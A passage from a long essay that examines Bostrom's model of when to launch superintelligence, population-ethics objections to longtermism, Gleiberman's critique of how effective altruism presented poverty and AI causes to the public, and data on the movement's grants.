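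Another commenter notes that, in the model, an 18.6% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 18.6% of people, chosen by lot, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The lottery would kill more than a billion people, and almost everyone would call it monstrous. Yet the survivors could still have children, so anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the risk of killing everyone is worse. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would make people's lives much more unequal. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but both depend on factors the model leaves out.

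Bostrom doesn't use the model to recommend a policy. He told critics that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct stance, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Häggström finds this too convenient, because policymakers may remember the comparison to surgery without its qualifications. Other readers object that superintelligence and death aren't the only options, since ordinary medical research might also extend life. Bostrom agrees that progress against aging would be a reason to wait longer.

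### People who would not otherwise exist

Any choice about when to launch superintelligence affects who is born, as climate policy does. Within a few generations, an early launch and a late one would lead to entirely different populations.

Suppose that after an early launch, the AI in control keeps people poor and ignorant, with lives only just worth living. A late launch would have let a different population flourish. The people who live under the AI cannot complain that the early launch made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Bostrom mentioned it in a 2003 footnote, observing that on a person-affecting view there would typically be no future people whose wellbeing our actions affect.

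A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the interests of later generations give us no reason to oppose the early launch. It also implies, very implausibly, that we have no reason for their sake to avoid exhausting the soil or poisoning the rivers they will depend on, provided their lives are still worth living.

The natural fix is to compare how well people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be, rather than ask whether particular individuals are better or worse off. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which they have worse lives is worse. This explains what is wrong with the early launch and still allows that failing to create people is no loss. But it also restores most of the case for longtermism because, as Greaves and MacAskill pointed out, some catastrophes would leave a huge population whose lives we could affect.

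### Whether happy lives make the world better

Someone who accepts that repair can still agree with Narveson that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Most people don't think a couple makes the world worse by deciding not to have a child who would have been happy.

However, "neutral" cannot mean "equally good". A couple might be able to have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child were as good as having no child in both cases, the good life and the better life would be equally good, which is false. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that a world with an extra happy person cannot be ranked against the world without that person.

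The philosopher John Broome showed that this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms. An example uses two groups of equal size, people now alive and people who might be added, and higher numbers mean better lives.

| | People now alive | Added people |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 6 | none |
| World B | 6 | 1 |
| World C | 4 | 4 |

World B is no worse than World A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. World C is better than World B, because the same people exist and have more wellbeing in total, shared equally. So World C cannot be worse than World A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet people now alive have a third less wellbeing in World C than in World A, and the only thing to offset their loss is adding people, which was supposed to be neutral.

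This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes neutrality will protect the living from the claims of possible people. One solution is to let the ranking of two worlds depend on which other worlds are available, but it seems odd that the ranking of B and C could reverse just because A became possible.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggests another test, in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. He is confident that nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, although on the strict view nothing much would be wrong. Another commenter doubts that people care so strongly about posterity, citing falling birth rates and survey answers like those Shulman and Thornley report. Even if people do care strongly, their concern need not grow with the number of future people, just as the farmer's didn't, so horror at infertility doesn't support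 Bostrom's arithmetic.

### Preventing terrible futures

Most people who see no duty to create a happy child would still think it very wrong to create one who would live only in agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry. The usual explanation is that a miserable child exists and has a complaint, whereas nobody exists to complain when a happy child is never conceived.

The asymmetry gives future people a great deal of weight when their lives might be terrible. Bostrom's model includes long, good lives and sudden death, but a forum user called cousin_it describes a worse outcome, in which a few people control the AI and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose one in a hundred failures led to this outcome and produced 10¹⁴ miserable lives. Launching with an 18.6% risk of failure would then create 186 billion such lives in expectation, over twenty times the number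 of people now alive. Someone who gave no weight to creating happy people would still have an overwhelming reason to wait.

The drawback is that almost any long future will contain some misery. If one in a thousand of those 10¹⁴ lives were not worth living, there would be 100 billion bad lives. If happy lives count for nothing, preventing those bad lives might seem worth even the deaths of everyone now alive. Defenders can reply that happy lives offset miserable ones without making a future better than an empty one. This avoids the worst conclusion, but they must then explain why happiness can make up for suffering yet add nothing by itself.

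Person-affecting views are a good objection to the longtermist argument that extinction is so bad because many happy people would never be born, but not to longtermism as a whole. A version strict enough to give the far future no weight must also give no weight to the harm of leaving later generations a ruined world. More plausible versions give us reason to improve the world they will live in, or at least to prevent it from being terrible.

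### Which side is cautious

Counting only people alive today can justify risking everyone's survival to build superintelligence, whereas the critics in earlier cases feared that longtermists would sacrifice the living to make humanity slightly safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum user wolajacy (2026) argues against pausing AI development on the ground that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", a line very similar to Bostrom's.

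Concern for the future can be reckless too. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. On the total view, if these AIs were conscious and there were enough of them, their happiness could outweigh the loss of every human being. A longtermist who wants humans to survive therefore needs a further reason to value humanity in particular. People alive today could also reasonably object to being replaced, however happy their replacements were.

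Even a modest concern for later generations changes the timing considerably. One commenter reworked Bostrom's model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. People alive today could still expect to live another thousand years.

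## Gleiberman's study of what effective altruism tells the public and its members

In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the leaders of effective altruism cared about existential risk from the start but told the public mainly about poverty. For years effective altruists were best known for urging people to buy malaria nets. When MacAskill published his book on longtermism in 2022, many journalists and academics wondered why a movement against poverty had taken up AI and the distant future. The usual explanation was that its leaders had changed their minds.

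If that is right, people moved by the suffering of the poor gave their time and trust to leaders who hoped to redirect them to other causes.

### How Gleiberman studied the movement

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without joining in. The collection grew to over 12,000 texts, and the paper draws on 4,836 of them. Three forums supplied 1,197: 849 from the Effective Altruism Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, defunct since 2014. The other material included blogs, podcasts, tax forms, grant databases and archived copies of deleted web pages. Most of it dates from 2006 to 2022.

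Gleiberman combined close reading with tracing how organizations' websites changed and where grants went. The study used no interviews because Gleiberman expected forum posts to be more candid, given that the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organization, advises members to consult it before they speak to outsiders. That choice is reasonable, but it gave the people quoted no chance to explain what they meant.

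Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders, posts that moderators recommended and debates about outreach, and provided links so readers can check the context. The paper doesn't count the texts for and against its thesis, so it can show that prominent effective altruists discussed using one cause to attract people to another, but not how common this was.

### The early years

The movement grew out of two organizations that began in 2007. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. In Oxford, Toby Ord announced Giving What We Can on Felicifia, and he relaunched it with MacAskill in 2009. Its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in developing countries. MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise students on careers, and in February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson set up the Centre for Effective Altruism.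 GiveWell had by then begun to explore riskier, less proven ways of giving, with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. This project became Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, which had made AI safety a priority by 2016.

Gleiberman lists many facts that fit badly with the familiar account, repeated in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, that effective altruism first focused on poverty and factory farming and that longtermism grew out of it later. Ord met Bostrom in 2003 and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create the group's first logo. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the health statistics he used to compare charities, and by 2006 Matheny was already promoting work on existential risk as the most cost-effective way to save lives. In 2007 Carl Shulman,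 who later calculated what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, posted an agenda on Felicifia that Gleiberman finds virtually identical to today's longtermism.

Crary (2026) now tells a similar story in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*. She notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name. But she thinks the movement wasn't oriented toward AI, even though it came out of discussions about AI. I think this is the best reading of the evidence. The founders knew the arguments about existential risk very early and took them seriously, but it doesn't follow that they saw malaria nets only as a way to attract recruits. Beckstead was giving money to fight poverty while he wrote his dissertation, and there is no reason to think either concern was a pretense.

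MacAskill's case is harder to judge. In 2022 he wrote that it had taken him "a long time to come around to longtermism". But in 2012 he had noted approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animal suffering and are often then convinced by the arguments about existential risk. Both statements could be true if he changed his mind slowly. Still, his 2015 introduction to the movement, *Doing Good Better*, was by his own account all about helping the extreme poor, and its readers would not have guessed that he expected many of them to end up accepting the arguments about existential risk.

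Even Singer, the movement's most famous supporter, seems to have misjudged its leaders' priorities. According to Gleiberman, he apparently took his younger colleagues' interest in AI for a thought experiment. His 2015 book on the movement ends with a chapter about extinction, in which he tells readers not to mind if such discussions lead in strange directions. If Singer misjudged the leaders' priorities, someone who had only watched his TED talk had little chance of getting them right.

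### One vocabulary, two meanings

Gleiberman distinguishes "public-facing" effective altruism, a term the Centre itself has used, from the "core" effective altruism that leaders and committed members discuss among themselves. Both versions use phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems". These are what a 1939 study of propaganda called glittering generalities, words that listeners approve of without asking what the speaker means. Listeners infer the meaning from the examples, so if the example is a malaria net, they conclude that the movement is about malaria nets. If they complain later, the speaker can reply that the net was only an example.

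The main double meanings that Gleiberman finds are these.

| Phrase | In public | Among committed members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Evidence and reason | Controlled trials and measured results | Expected values that start from subjective estimates |
| The most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease, factory farming | Unsafe AI, engineered pathogens, stalled technology |
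| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming pills may help schooling more than books do | Preventing extinction may do more good than relieving poverty |
| The most effective charities | Those that provide nets, pills or cash | AI safety groups, policy institutes, the movement itself |

The charge is weak when applied to the word "impartiality". A longtermist who says that everyone counts equally believes this of both a child with malaria and someone born in a thousand years. The word's meaning doesn't change, and the longtermist draws a further conclusion from it, which listeners can examine and reject.

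The charge is much stronger when it comes to evidence. GiveWell and Giving What We Can built their reputations by telling people to give only to charities with proven results. But Karnofsky told GiveWell's board in 2013 that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the effect of spending on AI safety. Someone who trusts effective altruists because they use trials carefully has no reason to extend that trust to their guesses about AI. Gleiberman uses the term "credibility bridge" for the way shared words lead people to extend their trust from one kind of claim to the other.

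### The funnel

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, a model it took from marketing. People enter at the top as an audience with a casual interest. Some become followers, then participants who give to recommended charities, then contributors who run local groups or attend conferences, and a few reach the core. The Centre called people who drop out "leakage". At the top, people hear about Singer's drowning child thought experiment and GiveWell's charities. Further down they hear more about AI and the suffering of wild animals, and about changing careers instead of donating.

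The organizers of the movement's 2017 survey also reported that newcomers usually chose poverty as their top cause, and that AI seemed more appealing to them with time and exposure.

Most movements recruit like this to some extent, and few churches introduce visitors to their most difficult doctrine first. A funnel becomes deceptive when recruiters mislead newcomers about what they will find later. Some recruits felt misled in this way between 2013 and 2016, when the leading organizations were trying to reach as many people as possible. Gleiberman quotes a former employee of one organization who had heard people say, with a wink, that global poverty was just what they talked about to get people in the door. This is the charge of bait and switch, in which a seller attracts customers with one product and then offers another.

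The organizations later changed course. From about 2017 the Centre preferred to reach fewer people in more depth, partly because so many people thought effective altruism meant earning as much as possible and giving it to GiveWell's charities. A guide for local groups still suggested starting with poverty and animal welfare, but warned that newcomers might feel misled if nobody mentioned AI. Gleiberman thinks the organizations wanted recruits who were more likely to reach the core. That is probably part of the explanation, but if leaders had depended on the public misunderstanding, they would have had little reason to correct it.

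### What members wrote to each other

The most direct evidence of a strategy comes from a 2011 conversation on the forum Felicifia. A high-school student had noticed that the organization about to become 80,000 Hours always talked about saving lives and never about other causes. A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly right. Utilitymonster said the organization should talk publicly about lives saved, "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", and move resources to existential risk if an excellent opportunity came up. Gleiberman accepts Utilitymonster's claim to be a leader because Ord, MacAskill and other insiders used the forum and never disputed it.

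Here a leader recommends the strategy that the paper describes. But the same leader estimated that only 10% to 15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was interested in existential risk, so most members had presumably joined to help the poor. Utilitymonster also treated moving resources as a future step that depended on finding a good enough opportunity. This evidence does not fully support Gleiberman's conclusion that the founders considered poverty relief merely a first step in converting recruits.

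Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it raised visibility and eventually got people involved in "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander wrote that supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group he had helped to lead, gave priority to the long-term future, but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

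By the early 2020s the movement's interest in AI was no longer obscure, and members were debating how poverty charities could help its reputation. In 2017 one member had argued that success in fighting poverty would earn respect even from people who doubted the movement's other projects. Another later suggested large gifts to GiveWell's charities, because it looked suspicious to conclude that the best way to do good was mostly to pay privileged people high salaries. Gleiberman concludes that for many effective altruists the benefits to the global poor are "just silver lining".

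The paper's best-known quotation on this point is from Oliver Habryka, who helped to manage a fund for long-term causes. He wrote in 2021 that his primary reason for not wanting the movement to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would "violate some implicit promises" it had made to the outside world. Otherwise, he added, it would make sense to give low priority to basically everything else. Gleiberman reports this as Habryka's only reason, though Habryka called it his primary one, and describes it as a wish to preserve the public's perception of the movement, which Habryka did not say. Wanting to keep a promise is a different motive from wanting to protect a reputation, because it applies even when nobody is watching. Still, his remark is a striking admission, because it implies that the movement had led people to expect help for the poor.

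A bed net protects a family equally well whether the donor wanted to save lives, keep a promise or look respectable. The motive matters more over time, because donors who give to the poor for credibility can stop once they have enough of it or can get it more cheaply by supporting another cause.

### The link to transhumanism

Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a companion paper subtitled *Doing transhumanism better*, goes further and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome human limits, such as aging and death. In the 1980s and 1990s the best-known transhumanists were libertarians who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes argued that they would win more support by insisting that the new technologies be safe and available to everyone.

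Transhumanists had also begun to present their projects as good value for charitable donors. In 2002 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else than in helping to create superintelligent AI. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against aging, argued in 2006 that curing it would save more lives than any other work, since over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young. He thought this more important than feeding the starving. Bostrom and others placed more emphasis on the dangers of new technology. Gleiberman argues that longtermism is the same transhumanist program with its controversial origins removed, and that effective altruists used global poverty as a stepping stone toward it.

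Gleiberman's paper documents the shared people and goals well. Bostrom, for example, said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed advanced AI. However, the program doesn't depend on longtermism. De Grey pointed to people who were dying at the time, and Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence likewise counts only existing people. Someone can also reach longtermism from Singer's pond argument and temporal neutrality without any interest in living forever.

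Gleiberman also argues that warnings about AI help to promote it, because admitting the dangers protects transhumanists from the charge of blind optimism, and treating AI as inevitable leaves only the question of who should build it. It is plausible that the warnings have this effect, but almost impossible to test whether people give them for that reason, because praise and alarm would both count as advertising. The claimed motive also fits poorly with Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which Gleiberman treats as central to the strategy. Bostrom argued there for putting safety far ahead of speed, which would be odd if speed were his real aim.

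Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to make AI safer. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and other companies raced to build larger models. People who sincerely feared AI may therefore have helped speed up its development.

The companion paper is a draft chapter and is less finished than the main paper. The chair of the institute's research commission vetted it, while two anonymous reviewers commented on the main paper. Both papers come from a book-length study that Gleiberman described in 2023 as forthcoming, but it does not seem to have appeared.

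### One principle and several causes

Effective altruists can reply that the ambiguity is part of the idea. The aim of doing as much good as possible with limited resources doesn't specify a cause. Someone who thinks nobody can predictably influence the far future will conclude that we should buy bed nets or promote economic growth, while someone who thinks we can influence it, and that preventing extinction is the best way to do so, will choose AI safety. Estimates of how AI safety compares with bed nets vary enormously with such assumptions, so people who share the principle can easily support different causes, and newcomers may change causes as their assumptions change.

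This is a good answer to the suggestion that effective altruists must have designed the ambiguity. It doesn't excuse a recruiter who has already settled on AI as the priority but talks about bed nets because they are more appealing.

Gleiberman also accuses the movement of using a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a controversial claim (the bailey) and, when challenged, retreating to one that hardly anybody could deny (the motte). In Gleiberman's account, effective altruists promote AI safety until someone objects, and then say that they only want to help others. The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a similar charge in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*. Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, quotes him as calling the movement's stated goals "utterly banal", because everyone who sincerely tries to be charitable shares them. DeBoer thinks we should judge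 the movement by its unusual causes instead. Alexander replies that many alcoholics want to quit in principle, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous.

Chappell agrees that the basic idea is widely neglected, and rejects the motte-and-bailey charge because the easily defended view is the one he wants people to accept. He suggests asking whether people accused of this move would be satisfied if you accepted only the modest view, and whether they need the extreme view to justify what they ask of you. Chappell wants people to make helping others effectively one of their projects in life, alongside family, country and everything else they care about. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities has done what he asks, and she can see why she should without being a utilitarian.

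These are fair tests, but not everyone in the movement would pass them. Yudkowsky would not have been satisfied with a movement that only bought nets, since he valued that work as a source of recruits. Asking a donor to move money from nets to AI safety also requires much more than the modest principle. It depends on claims about how likely a catastrophe is, how much the donation would reduce the risk, and usually how many people might live later. A critic who challenges those claims deserves an answer about them, and saying that effective altruism just means doing good does not provide one.

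### When discretion becomes deception

A movement might do more good by keeping some of its beliefs quiet. Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if following it would require people to conceal or even reject it. Utilitarians have discussed this possibility since the nineteenth century, and Singer co-wrote a defense of esoteric morality in 2010. A utilitarian can say that the theory would be true even if it were better if nobody believed it.

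Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, points out that effective altruists cannot use this reply. He interprets effective altruism as a practical project, and the point of a project is to carry it out. If people who tried to do the most good always did less good than people who didn't try, the project would be pointless.

Sebo describes three ways in which effective altruism might be esoteric. It might require such indirect reasoning that the original aim almost disappeared, as if an astronomy club called itself a string theory club because string theory lies at the foundation of astronomy. It might require its members to deceive the public systematically, or to deceive themselves. Sebo tentatively thinks that effective altruism needs a moderate amount of all three, and that this is not much of a problem. For example, researchers should obviously not publish everything they know about making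 dangerous pathogens. He thinks longtermism can be dangerous too, because people could easily use it to rationalize definite harm to people now for a possible benefit to far more people later. He advises promoting it only together with respect for rights and other safeguards. He leaves open whether the movement is esoteric in a stronger and worse sense.

Sebo's defense covers information that might hurt people if it spread. The people Gleiberman quotes mostly kept quiet about AI because it sounded strange and would put recruits off, which is much harder to defend. A student choosing a career on an organization's advice has a strong claim to know which problem its leaders consider most important. Sebo himself warns that systematic deception risks exposure, and the recruits who felt tricked show that even a milder lack of candor can do harm.

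Longtermists also face an unusually strong temptation to mislead. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 for AI safety saves 100 expected lives, so a slightly dishonest talk that raised $5,000 would seem to save 5,000 expected lives. Someone who went by expected value alone would need a very good reason not to give the talk. The usual reason given is that dishonesty destroys trust in the long run, but this again makes people's protection depend on a forecast. Listeners are safer with a longtermist who thinks misleading them is wrong regardless of the expected value.

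### How much the quotations prove

Gleiberman has "no doubt" that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good, and accepts that longtermists act out of conviction. The complaint is that the public saw different priorities from those that guided the movement's leaders, not that the movement's core believes in a "cold utilitarianism", a phrase the main paper doesn't use.

The paper doesn't refute longtermism either. Gleiberman regards debates about whether such positions are consistent as a distraction from what people do in their name. But whether $100 does more good when spent on nets or on AI safety doesn't depend on how anyone has advertised the choice. Forum posts also cannot support the paper's claim that people who move down the funnel are being indoctrinated more than they are learning. People sound much the same whether a good or a bad argument persuaded them, so the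 only way to tell is to examine the argument.

Like Habryka's remark, a 2022 comment by MacAskill reads differently in full. He recommended having a "toolkit of memes" and choosing between talk of existential risk and talk of longtermism to suit the audience. Gleiberman takes this as a sign that leaders wanted whatever messaging would produce the outcomes they favored, but MacAskill was discussing ideas "that we believe". Most people trying to persuade someone start with the true point that the listener will care about most. This misleads if they leave out the belief that will shape what they ask for next. The 2011 advice on Felicifia comes much closer to doing that than MacAskill's comment does.

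Members disagreed openly about how to present the movement to the public, and Gleiberman quotes three of them. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name the cause they thought best, and complained that people who gave only to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit found the case for the far future convincing, but was uneasy that the core's views differed so much from the public material. With some exaggeration, he compared the movement to a conspiracy or a church. Another member had come for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, but "never felt duped". People coordinating a deception don't usually argue about it on a public website, so the disagreement counts against one. But it would have done little to inform people who knew the movement only from MacAskill's articles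 and talks.

The paper's way of classifying people is a more serious weakness. Gleiberman calls many of those who put poverty first "grassroots effective altruists" and places them partly inside and partly outside the movement. Anyone who defines the movement this way will find that it is really about AI, however many of its supporters care most about malaria. Gleiberman justifies the definition by arguing that the founders, leaders and funders decide what the movement does. If so, and if helping the poor is mainly a way to attract recruits and earn credibility, one would expect those funders to spend far less on it than on AI, and the most committed members to care little about it.

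## What effective altruists fund and whom they say they care about

Global health receives more of effective altruists' money than any other cause. Their organizations directed about $2 billion in 2025, and Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that half of it went to global health. About 30% went to reducing catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics, up from about 20% the year before.

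### Grants by cause

Most of this money passes through two organizations. GiveWell funds global health. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds many causes, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. It accounts for about half the total, and its priorities differ sharply from other funders', according to Moore's rough estimates for 2025.

| Cause | Coefficient Giving | Everyone else | All together |
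|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 35% | 70% | 50% |
| Catastrophic risks | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate change | not listed | 10% | 5% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term risks and only $150 million to global health. Moore's figure for long-term risks is similar, at half of $1 billion, but Moore's figure for global health is more than twice as high. The funder's own figures fit Moore's better. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals together, while Jacobin's figures leave only $350 million for everything except long-term risks. Some of the gap may come from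 what each source counts as global health, because Coefficient Giving also funds medical research and campaigns to build more housing in American cities.

Global health's share used to be larger. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Better data that Jacco (2025) added to *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* showed GiveWell's funding holding steady, so AI was not simply taking money from the poor. Jacco had at first suspected that it was, and withdrew some of the post's conclusions after adding the data. A commenter on the post calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist causes, 21% for movement-building and 23% for animals.

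Spending has grown very fast since then. The figures below come from GiveWell (2025), GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) and Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, global health | $397 million | $418 million | over $400 million by July, perhaps $1 billion for the year |
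| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

(Moore credits GiveWell with about $490 million for 2025, apparently by counting what donors gave instead of what GiveWell granted.)

In 2024, GiveWell's grants were more than twice as large as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety. In 2026, the two may be about equal. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

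The largest grant Coefficient Giving has announced is for malaria nets. Together with GiveWell, it is giving $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the nets save lives at the usual cost of $4,000 to $5,000 per life, they will prevent between 55,000 and 69,000 deaths. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It has also raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, but it calls this increase a one-off surge, whereas it hopes to keep expanding its work on AI.

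These sums are hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists fund poverty relief only to attract people to the movement, because a funder who wanted only a good reputation could get one for much less money. The sums are consistent with a milder claim, that the movement's largest funder now gives AI and pandemics priority over poverty.

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. At $5,000 per life, that money would have saved about 70,000 people if GiveWell could have spent it as well as it spends the rest of its funds. GiveWell could probably have spent much of it well, since it reports needs far beyond what it expects to raise, including gaps that governments left when they cut foreign aid. If only people now alive count, the AI safety spending would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about one in 115,000 to do as much good.

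Spending on movement-building is harder to separate out. Moore puts Coefficient Giving's budget for promoting careers and effective giving at about $10 million a year, rising to $30 million in 2026. But the funder's AI safety figures also include "fieldbuilding", or finding and training people to work on AI safety. Kairos, which does this work, has announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Much of the movement's recruitment spending therefore goes toward recruiting people for AI safety.

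### Dividing the budget among worldviews

If Coefficient Giving compared all its options on a single scale, the poor might get nothing, because spending on animals or future people could score higher. In 2016, Open Philanthropy used chickens as an example, estimating that campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, whereas malaria nets cost about $100 for each year of human life saved. Someone who valued a hen's year as highly as a human's would therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as nets. The campaigns would still be 100 times as good if a human year counted for 100 hen years, but worthless if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.

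Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several worldviews and looking for the best grants within each. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favors one kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which favor measurable help for people now, especially the very poor; preventing global catastrophes; scientific and technological progress; and animal welfare.

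Part of the case for spreading money across worldviews is that returns diminish. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums of money and ten worldviews. One sum does 5*X* of good under the best worldview and *X* under each of the others, but spending all ten sums on a single worldview does only twice as much good as spending one. Putting one sum into each worldview then achieves 5*X* + 9*X* = 14*X*, while spending everything on the best worldview achieves 10*X*.

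Spreading the money across worldviews protects present people only if the best worldview isn't much better than the others. If it is *b* times as good as the others, spreading the money achieves (*b* + 9)*X* and concentrating it achieves 2*bX*, so spreading does more good only when *b* is below nine. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets. If *b* is 4,000, concentrating the money does almost twice as much good as spreading it. Open Philanthropy accepted that a difference of this size would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

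In its second argument, people with different values make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Each might want whoever becomes rich to spend some of the money on everyone's causes. Under the same assumptions about diminishing returns, the rich person's own cause would lose at most about half of what it could have gained, and the other causes would gain a great deal.

Coefficient Giving now relies most on a third argument, that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. It therefore divides money mainly by how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will fail to do the most good by any single standard. This protects people alive today, because adding more future lives to the calculation changes only how the funder spends its budget for catastrophic risks and does not reduce the money for malaria.

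But this safeguard isn't fixed, because Coefficient Giving has no formula for dividing money among worldviews and might change its approach if one came to seem overwhelmingly better. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive writes that some budget decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum, even though nearly every program has more money in 2026. The method also reserves money for worldviews without giving any particular child a claim to be saved.

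It also applies only to very large donors. Open Philanthropy didn't think it made sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. A smaller donor who is convinced by the argument for AI safety can give nothing to the poor and still follow this advice.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said that working on varied causes, some of them easy to understand, would help journalists and other casual observers see its values and could make a long-term difference to its "brand and credibility". This was one of its lesser reasons, and it supports Gleiberman because it is close to the motive that Gleiberman attributes to the movement. However, Open Philanthropy stated it publicly, alongside arguments that would justify the same grants even if no one else knew about them.

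### Wytham Abbey

Critics also object to what effective altruists spend on themselves. The best-known example is Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford. The charity Effective Ventures, formerly the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in April 2022 as an event venue. That October Gleiberman asked the Centre to confirm that it had paid about £15 million for the house and £1.5 million for a guesthouse called Lakeside. The Centre asked why Gleiberman wanted to know, then stopped replying, so Gleiberman obtained the title deeds from the land registry.

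The *New Yorker* had mentioned the purchase in August, but many members missed it. One wrote in the forum discussion *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey* that their trust in the Centre was already shaky and that this didn't help.

According to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto backed charity for under 6m*, Open Philanthropy provided £17 million for the manor house, about 3% of what it gave that year. Defenders argued that the movement needed somewhere to hold conferences and workshops, and that the house would cost much less than its price because it could be sold again. This was reasonable in 2022, but the house turned out to be a bad investment. Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for about £6 million, saying it didn't want to keep the property and gamble on the market. Even before running costs, it had lost about £9 million, enough to save over 2,000 lives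 through GiveWell's charities.

The decision to sell was also controversial. Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation of the venue, recommended ending its funding and selling the house. A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* suspected the real motive was public relations. They warned that the house would either stand empty for years or be sold at a huge loss, and thought it was probably better to keep using it.

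Longtermist estimates make it easier to excuse spending such as the purchase of a manor house. Someone who thinks that one more AI safety researcher might save millions of expected lives can justify almost any venue that helps to recruit one, and nobody can check afterward whether the spending saved those lives. Buying a manor house does not follow from longtermism, however, and a charity for the poor could make the same mistake.

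### The turn to AI

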